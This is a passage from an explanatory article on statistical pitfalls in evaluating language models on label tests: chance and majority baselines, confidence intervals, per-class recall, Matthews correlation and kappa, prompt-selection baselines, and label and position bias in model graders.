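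A third baseline separates those two cases. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, tested whether models can recognise a speaker's emotion. They also report the accuracy expected if a model's own answers were shuffled at random among the questions. This is each label's share of the answers times its label prior, summed over the labels. A score clearly above this figure means the answers depend on the input. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listened to sarcastic remarks, it scored 36.9%, compared with 10.0% for uniform guessing, 22.5% for its own answers shuffled, and 39.0% for always choosing the most common label. So the model made some use of the recordings, but a constant answer would have done slightly better.

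Another of their tests used transcripts of emotionally neutral sentences, for which "neutral" was always correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6%, and its answers scored the same when shuffled. When only one label is correct throughout a test, accuracy is just the share of answers with that label, so no score can show that a model read the text.

### How far luck can move a score

If a model's true accuracy is p, its score on n independent questions has a standard error of

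√( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of p. For guesses on 100 balanced two-label pairs, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 100), or 5 points, so the range is about 40% to 60%. The table gives the range for guessing on tests of several sizes.

| Number of pairs | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 56 (CB validation) | 37% to 63% | 21% to 46% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 24% to 43% |
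| 277 (RTE validation) | 44% to 56% | 28% to 39% |
| 1,000 | 47% to 53% | 30% to 36% |
| 9,815 (MNLI matched) | 49% to 51% | 32% to 34% |

Scores of 58% and 42% on 100 two-label pairs are therefore both compatible with guessing, and the 42% is not evidence that the model is reversing the labels.

Evaluators usually put the interval around the model's score instead, with the observed accuracy in place of p. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked this method on simulated tests whose true accuracies they knew. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark, uses the Wilson formula for its error bars:

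( p + z²/2n ± z √( (p(1 − p) + z²/4n) ÷ n ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

In this formula p is the observed accuracy, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For GPT-3's 26 correct answers out of 56 on CB, it gives 34% to 59%, compared with 33% to 59% from the simpler method. The choice of method hardly matters in the middle of the scale, but it matters a great deal for per-class recall when a label is rare. If a model gets none of CB's five neutral validation pairs right, the simpler method gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 43%.

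Both formulas assume that errors are independent. SNLI's annotators wrote several hypotheses for each premise, and a model that misreads a premise may get all of them wrong, which makes the true uncertainty larger. The usual correction accounts for correlation between questions that share a text, but Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were also too narrow on small tests.

A confidence interval for accuracy doesn't reveal label bias. On a large balanced test, a model that always answers "entailment" and one that guesses evenly between the labels both get a narrow interval around 50%.

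### Predicted labels against true labels

An evaluator can see label bias by counting how often the model gave each label for each true label. *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026) reports a case that shows why these counts are needed. The benchmark has 40,886 true-or-false questions about dynamical systems, which are mathematical descriptions of how something changes over time. Some questions give premises and ask what follows from them. Others require knowledge of a particular system, so the benchmark doesn't test only entailment.

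Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.2% of the questions correctly. Always answering "false" would have scored 50.5%. Its recall was 0.32 on true items and 0.88 on false ones, which gives these counts per 1,000 questions:

| | Model answers "true" | Model answers "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is "true" | 158 | 337 | 495 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 61 | 444 | 505 |
| Total | 219 | 781 | 1,000 |

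The correct answers are 158 + 444, or 602. (Thomas gives the share of "true" answers as 21.6%. The 219 differs slightly because the recalls are rounded.)

Three common measures condense such a table into one number. Balanced accuracy is another name for macro recall, the mean of the per-class recalls, and here it is (0.32 + 0.88) ÷ 2, or 0.60. The Matthews correlation for two labels is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

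where TP and TN are the correct "true" and "false" answers, FP the wrong "true" answers and FN the wrong "false" ones. With the counts above, it is (158 × 444 − 61 × 337) ÷ √(219 × 495 × 505 × 781), or 0.24. Cohen's kappa is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the chance-rescaling formula with zero set at the shuffled-answer baseline. Chance agreement is 0.219 × 0.495 + 0.781 × 0.505 = 0.503, so kappa is 0.20.

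The model beat giving the same answer every time by almost ten percentage points on 40,886 questions, where the standard error is about a quarter of a point. Its answers therefore contain some real information, although they lean strongly toward "false". Thomas describes the model's performance as near chance, but a lead this large might be due to chance only on a smaller test.

None of the three measures reveals that lean. The labels are almost equally common, so balanced accuracy nearly equals accuracy. The Matthews correlation even ranks Llama (0.240) above Mistral 7B (0.228), although Mistral was right slightly more often, at 61.3%, and its recalls of 0.67 and 0.55 were much closer together. On a balanced test, two models with the same accuracy can have different correlations, and the more lopsided model has the higher one. A model that was right on 60% of each label would have a correlation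 of only 0.20. Llama's bias shows in its recalls and in its share of "true" answers, which was 21.6% when it should have been 49.5%.

The measures are more useful when one label is more common than the other. The second row below shows a hypothetical case in which Llama's two recalls stay the same but only a tenth of the correct answers are "true".

| Share of "true" items | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Balanced accuracy | Matthews correlation | Kappa |
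|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | 60.2% | 50.5% | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 82.4% | 90.0% | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Only balanced accuracy stays the same. The Matthews correlation falls from 0.24 to 0.17 here, although Thomas calls it invariant to class balance. Evaluators should therefore be careful when comparing correlations across tests with different label shares.

Thomas's own protocol flags a model if its share of "true" answers is more than 10 points off, if its two recalls differ by more than 0.3, or if more than 0.5% of its replies are unusable. It also flags a correlation below 0.30 on reworded or slightly altered questions. Llama 3.1 8B gets flagged on every check except unusable replies. Of the four models Thomas tests this way, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets no flags.

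Scores on small groups of questions still need a confidence interval. On 68 questions about when a system changes its behaviour, Llama 3.3 70B had a correlation of −0.17, which Thomas reads as a sign that it had learned rules that are reliably wrong. If answers and labels were unrelated, the correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, and a result at least as far from zero as −0.17 would occur about 15% of the time. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation.

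### A score built from the weaker answer

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, the 2026 study in which Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8% by nearly always answering "yes", checks for label bias through its question design. Some of the inferences it tests are valid, such as from "Savir must be at the party" to "it is probable that Savir will be at the party", and others are invalid, such as from "might" to "probable". Each inference appears in a plain form ("Is it true that…?") and a negated form ("Is it false that…?"), which reverses the correct answer. Combining validity with question form gives four cells, two with "yes" as the correct answer and two with "no".

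*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* averages each model's accuracy separately for the two "yes" cells and the two "no" cells, and takes the lower average as the model's floor. The table shows this calculation for three of the paper's 29 models, in per cent.

| | Correct answer | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plain question | Yes | 99.7 | 44.5 | 97.7 |
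| Invalid, negated question | Yes | 87.8 | 54.4 | 37.2 |
| Valid, negated question | No | 16.0 | 43.5 | 76.1 |
| Invalid, plain question | No | 3.0 | 50.4 | 98.0 |
| Average where "yes" is correct | | 93.8 | 49.5 | 67.5 |
| Average where "no" is correct | | 9.5 | 46.9 | 87.1 |
| Floor | | 9.5 | 46.9 | 67.5 |
| Overall accuracy | | 54.8 | 46.3 | 81.8 |

Giving the same answer every time scores 0, the lowest possible score. Answering at random scores 50%, which only nine of the 29 models exceeded. Two other shortcuts also score exactly 50%: accepting every inference as valid while handling the negation correctly, and judging every inference correctly while overlooking the negation. The first would still score roughly 75% overall because most of the inferences are valid.

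The floor can still be higher than a model's accuracy in its worst cell, because high accuracy in one cell can offset low accuracy in another. Gemma 4 31B had the highest floor but answered only 37.2% of negated questions about invalid inferences correctly. No model reached 50% in all four cells, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, with 49.1% in its worst. The experimenters switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these results are for quick answers.

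A model with a low floor may still have learned something from the text. Llama 3.1 8B's recalls on ChaosBench-Logic would give it a floor of 32%, well under chance, although it beat the constant answer there by a wide margin. The floor indicates how far a user can trust the answers before any bias correction. It also tends to be low on small tests, because it is the lower of two noisy recalls. With 50 questions for each answer, pure guessing gives an average floor of about 46%.

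### A run with the premise removed

A model can pass all the checks so far by relying on cues in the hypothesis, since its answers would still vary with the text and might be evenly spread across the labels. The next step is to run the same prompts without the premises and tabulate the answers again. If the score barely drops, the test gives little evidence that the model compares the two texts. But as the partial-input studies showed, the model might still use the premise when it has one. The check also can't detect cues that depend on both texts, such as word overlap.

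Chen and colleagues' emotion test applies the comparison to speech. When the words and the tone of voice expressed the same emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8% from the transcript alone and 40.2% with the recording added. Because the two scores are so close, the higher one is weak evidence that the model used tone of voice. When the words were neutral and only the voice carried emotion, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B scored 34.0% from the recording alone and 19.8% when it also had the transcript. Adding an input can therefore lower a score by leading the model to rely on the wrong cue.

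When the premise is missing, an instruction-tuned model may say that it can't answer, or choose "neutral" every time. A drop to the majority baseline could therefore mean either that the hypotheses contain no usable cues or that the model gave no guess, so the evaluator should report how often the model chose each label.

### Several prompts, and the best of them

Repeating the test with differently worded prompts shows whether a result depends on the wording. The probability-operator questions came in five forms. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% with "Is it valid to conclude that…?" and its negation, but 50% with "Does it follow that…?" and "Does it not follow that…?". Across all models, accuracy was 29.2% on "Does it not follow that…?" and ranged from 48.8% to 58.4% on the other negated forms.

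The question's wording is probably partly at fault. In everyday English, "Does it not follow that…?" can be a request for agreement, and a model that interprets it that way will answer as if there were no negation. In a matched comparison, the models averaged 52.3% when the prompt used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". An evaluator who used only the second wording would have attributed too much of the error to the models. Several prompts can also share a flaw, such as the same awkward label words, and then agreement between their results proves little.

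The fairest summary is the average over the prompts with its spread. Reporting the best prompt instead gives luck more chances. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, account for this by comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, the probability that all t of them do is F(k)ᵗ. The best guesser's expected accuracy, which they call the maximum random baseline, is then

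(1 ÷ n) × the sum over k of k × ( F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ )

If a model guesses on 100 two-label questions, its expected accuracy is 50% with one prompt, but the expected best score across ten prompts is 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, the expected best score would reach 57.5% only with more than 10,000 prompts. The same reasoning gives the probability that luck alone would match a particular result. Guessing gets at least 60 of 100 questions right 2.8% of the time with one prompt, and the best of ten prompts does so 25% of the time.

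Yauney and Mimno applied the maximum random baseline to six models of about 7 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned, on 16 tasks with at most 200 examples each. They compressed the models to make the tasks harder, and picked the best score from up to 200 sets of solved examples. Of the 288 best scores, 255 beat the ordinary random baseline, but 56 of those (22%) did not beat the maximum random baseline. Instruction tuning didn't help, since the tuned models accounted for 31 of the 56. In published results that used ten prompts and mostly stronger models, only 3% to 6% of the scores that beat the ordinary baseline failed to beat the maximum one.

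The baseline applies to the data used to choose the prompt. If the evaluator then runs the chosen prompt once on fresh examples, the ordinary baselines are the right ones. It does not replace the majority baseline, because it assumes uniform guessing. For ten prompts on CB's validation set it is about 43%, but always answering "contradiction" scores 50%. It may also be too strict, because it treats the t attempts as independent, while one model's answers under ten prompts usually overlap. To use it, an evaluator needs only the number of prompts tried, which papers rarely give. In a sample of 20 papers from a 2023 conference, Yauney and Mimno found three that reported a best score over several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of attempts.

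### When a model does the grading

Evaluators increasingly use a second language model to grade free-form answers. This grader chooses between labels such as "accept" and "reject", so it can have label bias too, and its errors carry over into every score it produces.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 graders with reference labels on three benchmarks. On JudgeBench, where a grader must pick the correct one of two responses, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the labels 66.4% of the time. Random choices would agree about half the time, and the model's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.283. The model ranked 20th of the 21 graders on JudgeBench but fifth on MT-Bench, another of the benchmarks.

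Norman and colleagues' main result is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every grader. They attribute this to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But with chance agreement at that level, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67, or 0.78, and they report 0.48. Their agreement figures leave out the pairs that people judged to be ties, and kappa probably includes them, which would explain much of the gap. The JudgeBench comparison is easier to interpret.

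A grader can be consistent and still biased. For example, one that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it graded the same items again, with a reliability of 0.992, but it chose the response in one position 69% of the time even though each pair appeared in both orders. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend swapping the order of the responses, repeating the grading at least three times, reporting kappa and using at least two benchmarks.

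The solved examples in a prompt can also bias a grader. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They had it grade the same 200 answers each time, changing only the four examples in the prompt, and compared its verdicts with human verdicts. The agreement and kappa figures below are calculated from their counts.

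| Examples marked "yes" | Answers accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% | 0.36 |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% | 0.17 |
| 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% | 0.30 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% | 0.19 |

People accepted 56.5% of the answers. With three "yes" examples, the grader accepted 86.0%, yet its agreement with people was between its agreement for the two balanced sets. The last row stands out in the counts of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but not in agreement or kappa.

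With three "yes" examples, the grader accepted 94% of the answers that people accepted and 76% of those they rejected. If it made errors at the same rates on an entailment test, a model that guessed and was right half the time would appear to be right about 85% of the time.

Ahmad and colleagues found a smaller jump of the same kind on a second set of videos, and no matching drop when three of the four examples were marked "no". The evidence for this asymmetry is weak because they had only one set of examples skewed each way, and the "yes" set also had a different mix of question types. Their warning about relying on a single draw of examples is better supported. With one example in the prompt, the video system's score ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five draws. The first draw suggested a gain of 16 points over using no example, but the average gain was 6 points and not statistically significant.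 For tasks with a fixed set of labels, an evaluator can match the answers with a simple program instead of using a grader.

### What benchmark authors should report

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good benchmark, drawn from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. Several correspond to the checks above. Benchmark authors should state the score for random answers, the lowest and highest possible scores, and human performance. They should also test several wordings with the same meaning and report statistical uncertainty. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed, the authors had neither repeated their evaluations nor reported any uncertainty.

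The checklist does not ask for a majority baseline or per-class recall. A benchmark gets full marks on the random-performance item if it reports random performance for every task, so its authors could list 50% for a two-label test on which always choosing the more common label scores 90%. Readers would still be unable to recognise a model that had collapsed to one label.

A short table can fill that gap. This one uses Thomas's results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the interval and kappa calculated from them. The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the questions as independent, although many concern the same system.

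| Item | Llama 3.1 8B on ChaosBench-Logic v2 (2026) |
|---|---|
| Test | 40,886 true-or-false questions, 49.5% of them true |
| Prompt | One template, no solved examples, temperature 0 (no deliberate randomness) |
| Uniform-guess baseline | 50.0% |
| Majority baseline | 50.5% (always "false") |
| Accuracy, with 95% interval | 60.2% (59.7% to 60.7%) |
| Unusable replies | Under 0.01% |
| Recall | 0.32 on true items, 0.88 on false items |
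| Share of "true" answers | 21.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.60 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.24 |
| Kappa | 0.20 |
| Results by task | From a near-zero correlation on combining several indicators (67 questions) to a perfect score on factual recall (45 questions) |
| Run with the premises removed | Not reported |
| Other wordings | Correlation below 0.30 on reworded or altered questions; no second template |
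| Reading | Better than chance, but weak and strongly biased toward "false" |
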